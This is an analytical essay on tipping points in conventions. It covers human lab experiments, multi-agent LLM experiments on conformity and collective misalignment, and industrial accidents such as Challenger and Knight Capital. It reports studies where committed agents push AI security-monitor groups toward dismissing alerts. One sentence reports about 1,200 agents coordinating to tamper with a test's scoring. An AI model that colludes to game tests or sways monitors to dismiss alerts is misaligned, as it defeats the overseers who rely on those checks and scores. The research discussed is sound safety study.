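Wyse, Foxall and Tyson (2025), in *Tipping to Climate Action*, use this equation to show that the threshold is a fold. For a memory of three answers, G(h) is 3h² − 2h³, and the state dominated by the old name disappears when c reaches 1/9, or about 11%. For a memory of 12, it disappears at 24.2%, which matches the simulations. With a longer memory, random variation in the remembered answers averages out, and the threshold rises toward 50%.

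The equation also implies hysteresis. Once everyone uses the new name, it would persist even if the confederates left, because nobody would remember the old one. Centola and colleagues didn't test this, since their confederates stayed to the end.

### Conventions that most people would gain by leaving

The names in that experiment were equally good. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied groups whose convention had become harmful, and used no confederates. They divided 1,020 students at a laboratory in San Diego into 54 groups, most with 20 members.

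In each round, the students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one, students began to earn more from green, until all of them did. They knew this would happen. But when a pair chose different colours, both students paid a penalty, which was highest for someone whose colour was rare, so the first to switch paid the most.

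Their model predicts the threshold from two quantities. Let b be the benefit of choosing the better colour, p the maximum penalty and q the share of the group already on green. While green is in the minority, choosing it adds p(1 − 2q) to the expected penalty. Switching therefore pays once b exceeds that amount, which gives

threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

A benefit worth 40% of the penalty puts the threshold at 30% of the group. A benefit worth 14% puts it at 43%.

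Someone still has to switch first, at a loss, in the hope of speeding up the change. In the model, a student will do so at a threshold of 30% if they believe that their switch will bring the change forward by 1.5 rounds. At a threshold of 43%, they would have to believe that it will bring the change forward by about six rounds. Under the distribution of beliefs that Andreoni and colleagues estimated, more than half of students would switch first at 30%, and about 1% would at 43%. The model therefore predicts that groups will almost always change when the threshold is below 35%, and that the chance of change falls quickly to zero above it.

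They ran nine versions of the experiment with six groups each:

| Version | Threshold | Groups that changed, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Higher benefit | 30% | 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 |
| Poll on which colour people prefer | 43% | 5 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 |
| Groups of 10 | 43% | 3 |
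| Reward for the earliest adopters of the winning colour | 43% | 3 |
| Instant information about others' choices | 43% | 1 |

The model was right about 23 of the 24 groups in the first four versions, missing only the group that kept to blue at a threshold of 23%. This is slightly weaker evidence for the model because Andreoni and colleagues estimated the spread of beliefs from the students' own choices. But estimates from half of the versions also predicted behaviour in the others, and the model correctly sorted all ten of Centola's groups.

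In the baseline groups, every student eventually preferred green, but all six groups stayed on blue. Andreoni and colleagues call this a conformity trap. An outsider who saw only the choices would conclude that the students preferred blue, the mistake Granovetter had warned against. Letting students set the penalty themselves didn't get the group out of the trap either. They raised it over time, apparently to avoid the cost of a messy transition, especially if they had just lost money through a mismatch.

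The poll told students what the others wanted without changing the payoffs or the threshold, and five of the six groups abandoned blue. Instant information about behaviour hindered change in most groups. It showed would-be leaders how few people had followed them, so fewer students tried to lead. The students who led tended to be more tolerant of risk and less conformist. Even in groups that changed, most leaders would have earned more if everyone had stayed on blue throughout.

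### When the choice carries a party label

Many real habits reveal something about a person, unlike the choice of a colour or a name for a photograph. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022) tested whether this matters in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*. Around the 2020 US presidential election, they recruited about 800 people online and formed groups of 12, each made up of only Democrats or only Republicans. Members met in random pairs and earned more when their choices matched. Some groups chose between the symbols @ and #, while others chose between pictures of a triumphant Biden and a triumphant Trump. The payoffs were identical.

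Once a group had settled on one option, Ehret and colleagues changed the payoffs for a random half of its members so that the other option was always better for them. The rest still earned most by matching their partners. If the group tipped, these untargeted members would switch too.

With the neutral symbols, the new choice spread beyond the targeted half by an average of 69% of the maximum possible. The political pictures helped the groups agree at the start, when every Democratic group quickly settled on Biden and every Republican group on Trump, but the new choice then didn't spread measurably beyond the targeted half. Some targeted members took the money and chose the rival candidate's picture, while others refused, and the groups remained in costly disagreement. The simple models allow only two regimes, and this outcome is neither of them.

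Participants with stronger feelings for one side and against the other were less likely to switch, which supports identity as an explanation. Groups that had settled quickly also resisted change more, whatever their labels, so identity may not have been the only cause, although that finding came from an exploratory analysis. The election result had no detectable effect on average behaviour.

In terms of Andreoni's formula, a party label reduces b, the benefit of switching. If people dislike the new option enough, b becomes negative and the threshold rises above half of the group. A campaign for change can even reduce b. Ehret and colleagues cite the Meru District of Kenya in the 1950s, where a council of local leaders banned female genital cutting. Residents apparently saw the leaders as puppets of the colonisers, and commitment to the practice seemed to grow.

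### How much a laboratory group can stand for

The great advantage of these experiments is that researchers control the cause. Centola and colleagues could keep the task fixed and change the size of the minority, and Ehret and colleagues could change only the pictures. Researchers can't do that with a revolution or the spread of a new word. A historian who finds that a custom collapsed after a movement grew can't easily tell whether the movement caused the collapse or something else caused both.

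Controlling the experiments made them less realistic. The conventions were minutes old, a wrong answer in the naming game cost 10 cents, and the largest group had 30 members. Players in the online experiments were strangers who couldn't talk, and those in the naming game could punish a confederate only through the shared loss of a mismatch. Outside the laboratory, people build careers and friendships around a convention, and its opponents can tire or lose their jobs. Centola and colleagues accept that emotional attachment can add resistance. In their model, a moderate bias toward the old convention raises the critical mass only slightly, but results from Ehret's groups suggest that attachment can have a much larger effect.

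The experiments also show two of the three conditions for tipping: effects out of proportion to their causes, and reinforcing feedback, in which each convert makes the next more likely. They give weaker evidence for the third, limited reversibility, because none of them removed the cause afterwards to see whether the new convention would last. The closest evidence is the conformity trap, in which groups stayed with blue after the original reason for choosing it had gone.

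### Why estimates of critical mass differ so much

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), which reports similar tests on AI agents, collects estimates of the critical mass in groups of people. The figures from theoretical models range from 10% to 40%, and the figure from the naming game is 25%. Studies of women in leadership suggest 30% to 40%. Some historical accounts of linguistic, political and social change give figures as low as 0.3%. The highest estimate is more than a hundred times the lowest, but much of the gap could exist even if all the groups were alike.

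Estimates of critical mass differ partly because researchers count different people. In the naming model with a memory of 12, the committed share at the fold is 24%. The new name already makes up about 32% of all answers at that point, because some uncommitted players have adopted it by chance. A player who knew everyone's choices would gain by switching only once the new name reached 50%. Any of these three figures could be reported as the group's critical mass. In Granovetter's first crowd, counting only the instigator would give 1%, although the riot also needed 99 people with evenly graded thresholds. The second crowd also had an instigator, but no riot followed.

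Estimates of the critical mass also depend on how long a group is observed. The average naming game gave each player about 45 interactions, and in simulations of that length some minorities between 25% and 30% haven't yet won. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated committed people who move around a network and meet new neighbours. In many versions even a small minority won eventually, so they measured how long it took instead. If real groups behave like that, decades of records will show a lower critical mass than an hour in a laboratory. Historical accounts are also likely to give low estimates because they tend to start from changes that succeeded, and small movements that failed leave fewer traces.

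The model behind the 10% figure assumes that people pick at random among the names they have recently heard, whereas Centola's players pick the most common one. Results from the naming game fit the second rule and conflict with the 10% figure, at least for that task. The figures for women in leadership are weak for a different reason, because they come from observation and informed conjecture. No one varied the number of women on otherwise identical boards.

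The remaining differences in thresholds come from differences between the groups. In Centola's model, a memory of 100 interactions raises the critical mass to about 40%, while a committed minority of less than 10% is enough to switch a population that values the new option twice as highly as the old. Sparse networks lower the critical mass slightly. In Andreoni's experiment, changing the penalty for standing out moved the threshold from 43% to 23%, and a poll changed the outcome without moving the threshold.

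Nobody has yet worked out how much of the range between 0.3% and 40% is due to method and how much to differences between the groups. A percentage from one setting is therefore a poor guide to another unless we know something about what people want and what they lose by going against the group. The nurses who prefer to do discharge papers in the morning might need only a few allies if most of their colleagues privately agree. If afternoon paperwork has become a sign of loyalty to the old staff, even half the ward may not be enough.

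## Experiments with populations of AI agents

Researchers can now run the naming game with copies of a large language model as the agents instead of people. They give each copy the rules and its own record of recent rounds, then ask for its next move. The experimenter can start a group in any state and later remove the committed members, which makes limited reversibility much easier to test than with people. Companies have also begun to use groups of such agents for real work, so the stability of these groups now matters in practice.

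### Conventions that nobody programmed

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 agents in a group and paired them at random. Each agent chose one of ten letters, gained 100 points if its partner chose the same letter and lost 50 if not. It had a record of its last five encounters, and its instructions did not mention a larger group. With all four models tested (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama), the whole group settled on one letter. Groups of 200 did the same.

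The letters were equally good, yet some won far more often than others. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues cut the choice to two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no record chose M 50.8% of the time, so testing a single agent without a record would not have revealed a bias. In its second encounter, an agent nearly always kept its letter if it had matched its partner's and switched if it had not. The bias appeared in the third encounter. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, but an agent with the mirror-image record chose Q only 45% of the time. Overall, 56% of third choices were M. Each of these added another M to a partner's record, and M's lead grew.

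Next, Ashery and colleagues started groups from full agreement and added agents that always gave the other letter. A small committed minority produced a mixture of the two letters, and a large enough one converted everybody. The critical mass was about 25% in the human experiment, but in these groups it ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter even without committed agents. The method may explain part of this range, because the Llama 3 agents had a record of only three encounters, and a shorter memory lowers the threshold in Centola's model.

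Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may already know the naming game from their training text and so be repeating a known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that the favoured convention differs from model to model, which is hard to explain by memorised text alone. Knowing the rules would not lead an agent to favour M over Q, so the reply is convincing about the bias, but it is less convincing about the agreement itself, which any text on the naming game would lead a model to expect. The dispute matters little for stability, because a committed minority can overturn a convention whatever its origin.

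### How a group can stay opposed to its own leaning

Points for matching build conformity into the naming game. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, took the points away. Each of 50 agents held one of two opinions, such as "globalism" or "nationalism". At every step, the experimenters' program picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the opinions of the other 49, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and did not see its own previous answer. They used 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political and a few trivial, and nine models: four versions of Alibaba's Qwen, two of Google's Gemma 3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. (The 8B stands for eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.)

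Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents gave the clearest case of an outcome that depended on the starting split. When the agents were evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", the groups always moved to "gender self-identification". When 90% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", nearly every group stayed there. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups of the same model ended on "renewable energy" from every starting split. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents always reached the same outcome, even with the gender pair.

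To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how a single agent responds to the list. Let m be the number of agents holding opinion A minus the number holding B, divided by the size of the group, so that m is 1 when all hold A, 0 at an even split and −1 when all hold B. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent chooses A fits

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. β measures conformity. When β is 0, the agent picks at random, and the larger β is, the more closely the agent follows the majority. h measures bias, and a bias of 0.1 toward A has the same effect as moving 5% of the group from B to A. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field.

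The condition for two stable states follows in a few steps. If choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1, an agent's average choice is 2P − 1, which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. When each agent updates once per unit of time on average,

dm/dt = tanh[β(m + h)] − m

The group rests where the two terms on the right are equal. The slope of the tanh curve is never more than β, so if β is 1 or less, the curve crosses the line m only once and the group has one regime. If β is greater than 1 and the bias is small, there are three crossings: a stable state on each side and a threshold between them. As the bias toward A grows, the B state and the threshold approach each other and vanish in a fold, as in the cubic equation. At the fold, the curve and the line have the same slope, which gives β(1 − m²) = 1, or |m| = √(1 − 1/β). Putting that back into the resting condition gives the largest bias at which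 a group can still stay opposed to its own leaning:

|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 2, the limit is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. At β = 1.5, it is 0.577 − 0.439, or about 0.14. The last column of the table expresses each limit as the chance that an agent facing an even split picks the opinion it favours.

| Conformity β | Largest bias with two stable states | Chance of the favoured opinion at an even split |
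|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |

So at β = 3, agents can keep each other on B even if they would choose A nine times out of ten in a divided group. In a milder case, with β = 2 and h = 0.1, a group moves to A if less than about 60% of its members start on B. Above that threshold, it settles with about 97% on B.

De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the bistable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Smaller models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, conformed less and had fewer such pairs. To test the theory on whole groups, they took 20 random pairs per model and started groups with 95% of the agents opposed to the bias. As the theory predicted, groups whose pair fell in the bistable region mostly stayed opposed, and the other groups returned to the favoured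 opinion.

The shares depend somewhat on how the instructions are worded. The response remained S-shaped across five versions of the instructions, but β and h shifted enough that a pair could be bistable under one version and not under another. The 60% figure therefore describes only these 100 pairs under one set of instructions.

### After the committed agents leave

De Marzo and colleagues tested hysteresis directly. Alongside 50 ordinary Gemma agents, they placed 30 stubborn agents that always supported one side of the gender pair. They reduced this group to zero, added stubborn agents on the other side until there were 30, and then reversed the process. The ordinary agents kept their opinion until the opposing stubborn group reached a critical size, and then switched abruptly. On the way back, they switched at a different point. The same ordinary agents, under the same pressure from stubborn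 agents, could therefore hold either opinion, depending on which side the stubborn agents had supported earlier.

In another run, 35 stubborn agents converted the group, which kept the new opinion after they had gone. When the choice was between renewable energy and its opposite, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. The agents had no memory, so earlier events could influence them only through the list of current opinions.

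This is better evidence of limited reversibility than the human experiments gave, though "stable" here means only that the state lasted as long as the experiment did. A finite group will eventually cross the threshold by chance. The noise comes from individual choices and averages out as the group grows, so doubling the group roughly doubles the exponent in Kramers' formula. A state that ten agents would soon leave could therefore persist among a thousand for longer than anyone would run the experiment.

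*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) found the opposite. Its 12 agents acted as security monitors that could escalate an alert to a human or dismiss it. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters and was instructed to match its partner. Committed agents that always dismissed alerts replaced six of the 12 for either 5 or 30 rounds. When new honest agents then replaced the committed ones, the average dismissal rate returned close to its original level, even after 30 rounds.

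Replacing half the group with newcomers makes recovery easier. In a harder test, Magistrali and Shani removed the committed agents and left only the six remaining agents with their records. Average behaviour again moved back toward normal, but less completely, and all four groups later had periods when at least three quarters of the agents again chose dismissal. Magistrali and Shani attribute such episodes to fluctuations around a single stable state.

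Both results may follow from the rule that a second regime requires a response curve with a slope greater than 1 somewhere. At such a point, a small rise in the share of agents choosing an option produces a larger rise in the probability that the next agent chooses it. In De Marzo's equation, the steepest slope is β. Magistrali and Shani estimated that the slope in their groups was at most 0.90, though the margin of error extends past 1. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which also conformed relatively weakly in De Marzo's experiment. Because the two experiments also differ in task, memory and group size, comparing them can't show whether memory protects a group from lock-in or this model was simply unlikely to lock in.

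Magistrali and Shani also used only the response curve estimated from groups with no committed agents to predict the average rate of dismissal with two, four or five committed agents present. The largest error was less than one percentage point.

### Thresholds with a direction

The critical mass needed to change a convention in an AI population depends on which convention is being replaced and what is replacing it. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint and colleagues measured this threshold in both directions for every pair among eight emotion words, using four open-weight models. In groups of agents all running one DeepSeek model, a committed 3% could get the group to replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For a different pair, the figures were 21% and 29%. One word gave way to a rival spontaneously, and no committed group of any size could bring it back. With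 some pairs, Llama groups could not sustain either word and never settled.

Bias can produce this kind of asymmetry even when conformity stays the same. In De Marzo's equation with β = 2 and no bias, stubborn agents can tip the group in either direction once they make up about 16% of it. With a bias of 0.2, about 4% are enough to tip it toward the favored option, but about 28% are needed to tip it the other way. The equation leaves out the naming game's memory and rewards, so this calculation illustrates the mechanism rather than fitting Flint's data. It explains why a convention can strongly resist one alternative but give way easily to another. An engineer who tested a group's resistance to a single alternative would therefore learn little about its resistance to others.

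Group size also affects the outcome. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied agents that choose between two words and remember up to five encounters. Such an agent can have only 1,365 different memories, so they obtained the model's choice probabilities for each one and used these to simulate groups of any size. In small groups, early luck often decided which word won. As groups grew, the luck averaged out and the same word won more often. When OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest groups shown to 100% in the largest. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test on a few dozen agents can therefore fail to predict how a few thousand will behave.

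### Whether it matters who talks to whom

In all these groups, any agent could meet or see any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the same lists of probabilities to simulate up to 100,000 agents on networks where each agent met only its neighbours. Sparse networks slowed agreement, in one case twelvefold, but rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. Groups of 10,000 GPT-4o agents always chose "she" over "he" when everyone could meet, but 95% of the groups chose "he" when each agent had four neighbours.

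Networks had a larger effect on how firmly a convention held. When Passaro and colleagues placed committed agents at random, the median critical mass for replacing the favoured word in groups of Microsoft's Phi-4 was 29% if everyone could meet and 13% if each agent had four neighbours. Most other comparisons also showed a lower threshold with limited neighbours, so tests on fully mixed groups can overstate stability. For Llama 3.1 70B, however, the threshold for the favoured word rose from 24% to 31%. Fixed neighbours also helped Llama groups agree on "young" or "old", which they never did when fully mixed. The effect vanished when the simulation reshuffled the neighbours, because small clusters of agreement no longer had time to form.

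*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In that experiment, an agent stated how probable it thought a claim was, read another agent's figure and revised its own. Across eight models of up to nine billion parameters, the choice of network changed the final belief in false claims by at most 11 percentage points in groups of 12 agents, while the choice of model changed it by up to 82. Stubborn agents also had a different effect. In simulations of 10,000 agents, making 10% of them stubborn shifted the average belief by at most 15 points. Its main effect was to prevent agreement. With one Qwen model, the share of groups that reached agreement fell from 91% to 17%.

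The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both experiments found that the network seldom determines which side wins. Passaro and colleagues found that it had large effects on the critical mass and the speed of agreement, in a game that rewards agents for matching. Dhayalkar's agents had no reward for matching and often moved away from the figure they had just read, so a committed group could rely much less on conformity. A network probably matters most where the task pushes agents to agree.

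Agents can also form the network themselves. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents that chose their own contacts while discussing politics sorted themselves into opposing camps. When the experimenters imposed a random or fixed network, one camp came to dominate.

### Whether aligned agents make a safe group

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that aligning each agent does not guarantee collective safety. Their experiment supports this less directly than it seems to, because "misaligned" means opposed to the side the same group would choose from an even split. A Gemma group that settles on its less favoured view of gender has taken a position in a political dispute but has not done anything its developers forbade. A group that leans toward cats and gets stuck on dogs is harmless. The renewable energy result suggests that a strong enough leaning protects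 a group, and developers presumably try to give their models a very strong leaning against serious harm. But the table above shows that the more the agents conform, the stronger the leaning has to be.

The bias in the equation is also measured by showing an agent a divided group, not by questioning it alone. Magistrali and Shani compared agents alone and in groups, using two borderline alerts that differed only in whether one minor record was missing or late. An agent on its own dismissed the alert with the missing record 39% of the time and the one with the late record 34% of the time, and even that gap depended on the order of the options. In groups without committed agents, the gap was 28 points in the opposite direction. Flint and colleagues had found a similar effect when agents chose between "her" and "his". Groups settled on "her" with two models and on "his" with two others, although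 single agents of all four had almost the same tendencies.

Neither borderline alert had a correct answer, so Magistrali and Shani added a written rule that forbade dismissal when a required record was missing. A single agent followed the rule almost perfectly. Honest agents chose dismissal more often when committed agents argued persuasively for it, though the range of responses was narrow. An explicit rule seems to help a good deal, but the evidence is limited to one small model on one task.

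Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger support in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, because they judged agents against ethical standards. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams working as a consultancy or a software company. The teams met business goals better but kept to the standards less well, because agents working on a narrow part of a task lost sight of ethical limits on the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. Conformity was not the main cause. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) finds that agents need to know the safety goals of the whole system and have the authority to act on them. This kind of organisational failure does not require a tipping point, and restoring the missing information might be enough to reverse it.

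Groups can also agree on something bad without the feedback that tipping requires. If every agent has the same bias, they will all reach the same opinion whether or not they influence one another. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that bias far outweighed mutual influence in the models it tested. In Dhayalkar's experiment, with four of the eight models, groups came to believe false claims, mainly because each exchange slightly raised the agents' confidence. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) proposes starting groups from random opinions and checking whether the final opinion depends on the initial ones. If it never does, the group has only one regime, even if its agents all agree. In De Marzo's Gemma groups, the final opinion depends on the initial ones for the gender question but not for energy.

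It is unclear whether stronger models will be more or less prone to lock-in. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tended to follow the majority more closely than smaller ones of the same family, but the effect was pronounced only for Qwen 2.5. They also ran their models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. However, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites Weng and colleagues' comparison of eleven models, in which the larger ones were more independent. In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, the smaller models changed their opinions more during discussion.

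The kind of question may explain some of this. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) repeated Solomon Asch's test, in which people hear a unanimous group give a wrong answer. Models that could reliably solve the tasks conformed 10% of the time, compared with 32% for Asch's human subjects, and each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the leading models it tested conformed, but hardly at all toward answers far from their own. Most of De Marzo's opinion pairs have no right answer, and one would expect conformity to be strongest on such questions. Lock-in is therefore more plausible on matters of judgement, such as whether a patient is ready to go home, than on arithmetic.

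The general claim holds despite these objections, because a few clear counterexamples are enough to disprove a guarantee, and these come from different tasks and mechanisms. The claim that a group can stay locked in after the pressure ends has much narrower support. It holds for particular models, questions and instructions, in groups of agents without memory, and it failed in the one close test with memory. The percentages should not be applied to any working system. About 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated outside these experiments in July 2026 to tamper with the scoring of a test, but they could write to one another about anything, whereas the laboratory thresholds come from games with two or a few permitted answers.

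## Accidents, blackouts and market crashes

An explosion at a chemical plant can't be rerun like an experiment on a group of AI agents, so investigators have to piece together the plant's history from wreckage, records and the memories of people who may face prosecution. But these histories follow real organisations over months or years, which no experiment on a laboratory group has done.

### How practice drifts toward an unseen limit

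The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen designed safety systems for hazardous plants before he turned to studying the companies that ran them. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) starts from the fact that rules never fully specify how to do a job, so workers always have some choice. Three boundaries limit that choice. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

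Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier methods to avoid overload. Together these pressures usually move work toward the limit of safety. Conditions vary from day to day, so people try slightly different methods and keep the ones that save time or money. Safety campaigns push work back from that limit, but only while they last.

Managers can see bankruptcy coming, and workers notice when they are exhausted. The limit of safety is harder to see, partly because hazardous systems have several layers of defence. When one layer fails, the others still prevent an accident, so nothing visible happens.

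Suppose doctors on the imaginary ward make one dangerous prescribing error a day, and a pharmacist, a nurse and a barcode scanner each catch nine errors in ten. One error in a thousand gets past all three, so a patient comes to harm about once every three years. If the nurse stops checking, harm comes about once every 100 days. But a nurse who tries this for a month has roughly a three in four chance of seeing no harm, and may reasonably conclude that the check was unnecessary. If the pharmacist then stops too, trusting the nurse to catch mistakes, a patient comes to harm about every ten days. How much one person can safely skip depends on what the others are skipping, and they may work in different departments.

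Rasmussen found this pattern in the loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The accident killed 193 people. One part of the company accepted too many passengers, and trucks came aboard overloaded. Another part of the company put the crew under time pressure and moved the ship to a port where it needed a different docking procedure. Each decision saved someone money or effort, and nobody could see them all together.

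After such a history, an ordinary slip can be enough to cause the accident. Rasmussen argued that preventing that slip would only have delayed the accident until another slip occurred. Similarly, in the cubic equation, a kick that is harmless at r = 0 tips the system at r = 0.3. Steady pressure on costs and effort can cause such drift without any feedback, so drift alone is not yet tipping. Feedback arises if each harmless shortcut becomes normal and makes the next one look smaller.

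### The Challenger launches

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets. Under the original design, no gas was supposed to reach the rings, but gas had damaged one on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, studied the damage and concluded that the ring would still seal, and that a second ring would hold if the first failed. The shuttle kept returning safely, and when the engineers found worse damage after later flights, they widened the range they considered acceptable.

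The evening before Challenger's last launch, freezing weather was forecast, and Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 12°C, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers objected that the data did not support such a limit, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) reconstructed these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* and called the process the normalisation of deviance. She argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures for accepting risks, and that following them had led managers to accept this one. She rejected the common explanation that they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. Like Rasmussen, she describes a series of small steps, but she gives pressure a different role. In her view, tight budgets and schedules had shaped what people at NASA took for granted,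 so few of them felt they were giving up safety to save money or time. If she is right, replacing the managers would have made little difference.

In July 1985, though, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned in a memo that a failed joint could kill a crew. He had a rough idea of where the limit was but could not prove it, and by then NASA expected proof that a launch was unsafe.

NASA redesigned the joint and did not fly the shuttle again for 32 months. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and the accident board found that NASA had come to treat these strikes as a maintenance problem. NASA may therefore have returned to its old way of judging evidence even after a very large disturbance, as one would expect of a regime, although two accidents 17 years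 apart are weak evidence for this.

### Accidents that need no drift

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (1984) argued that some systems will have serious accidents even if nobody cuts corners. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee or quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to intervene. A nuclear power station has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but easy to understand, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can go months without affecting the others.

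Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup supply could not reach them because its valves were closed. A relief valve on the reactor then opened, as designed, but stuck open. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was closed. Other instruments suggested that the reactor system held too much water, so the operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted. Each fault was minor and familiar, but nobody had planned for all of them to happen together.

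According to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026), the Microsoft outage of November 2026 brought down email around the world for about a day. It happened only because a hidden defect in Windows combined with a surge of traffic from the Teams service while some gateway capacity was missing.

The two theories call for different remedies. If Rasmussen is right, relieving the pressure on staff and showing them where the limits are should help. For Perrow, extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding more parts that interact, so a dangerous system must be simplified, slowed or shut down. The theories also predict different histories, since drift should leave a record of shrinking margins, whereas a normal accident can follow years of unchanged margins.

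Three Mile Island fits Perrow's theory less well than he suggested. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out that a relief valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and that the operators in Pennsylvania never received a warning about it. Better management might have prevented the accident. Critics also complain that analysts tend to judge how complex a system was only after it has failed. Perrow did not claim to explain every disaster, and he attributed the *Challenger* disaster to ordinary failures by the people in charge.

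### A temporary pipe and an old piece of code

Some disasters start with a single change on a known date. In March 1974, staff at the Nypro chemical works near Flixborough in England found a crack in one of six linked reactors, which held hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid used in making nylon. They removed the reactor and joined its neighbours with a temporary pipe. The two openings were at different heights, so the pipe had a double bend. It had flexible bellows at each end and scaffolding underneath. The only drawing of it was in chalk on the workshop floor. The post of works engineer was vacant, and nobody calculated how the pressure would act on the bend.

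The plant restarted on 1 April and ran for two months with some stoppages but no trouble from the pipe. On 1 June the pipe gave way, and the escaping vapour exploded. The blast killed 28 people, destroyed the works and damaged about 1,800 houses. Few office staff were on the site because it was a Saturday.

The official inquiry concluded that the pipe had failed at a pressure slightly higher than any it had previously been under, but too low to open the safety valves. Some engineers have since argued that a smaller pipe broke first. On the inquiry's account, the change left the plant running normally but removed most of its margin, as the permanent step from r = 0 to r = 0.3 does in the cubic equation.

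Rasmussen nevertheless lists Flixborough among the accidents caused by gradual migration toward danger. Both descriptions fit, because installing the pipe was a sudden change, but the company had also let a situation develop in which nobody on site was qualified to stop it.

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, underwent a step change when it updated its software. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent out the firm's orders but missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003 but had left it on the servers, and a change in 2005 had disconnected the counter it used to determine when an order was complete.

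For several days nothing happened, because no order used the switch. Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without end. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which then failed in the same way. In 45 minutes Knight traded 397 million shares, and according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, it lost over $460 million. Investors rescued it within days, and a rival took it over the following year.

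The quiet period before each failure was poor evidence of safety. Nypro's two months of experience at ordinary pressures revealed little about higher ones. Nobody at Knight used the switch for several days, so that period provided no evidence about what would happen when someone did. Knight's staff could stop the faulty trading by disconnecting the servers, but no similar step could reverse the failure at Flixborough. Knight still lost its independence because of the capital it had lost.

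A single change can also hit many organisations at once. Reuters' *Global tech outage eases after widespread disruption, new focus seen on risks* describes how a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airlines, broadcasters, banks and hospitals in July 2024. The affected computers failed because they all received the same file. Most would have failed even if they had not been connected to one another, so this part of the damage was not a cascade.

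### How one failure sets off others

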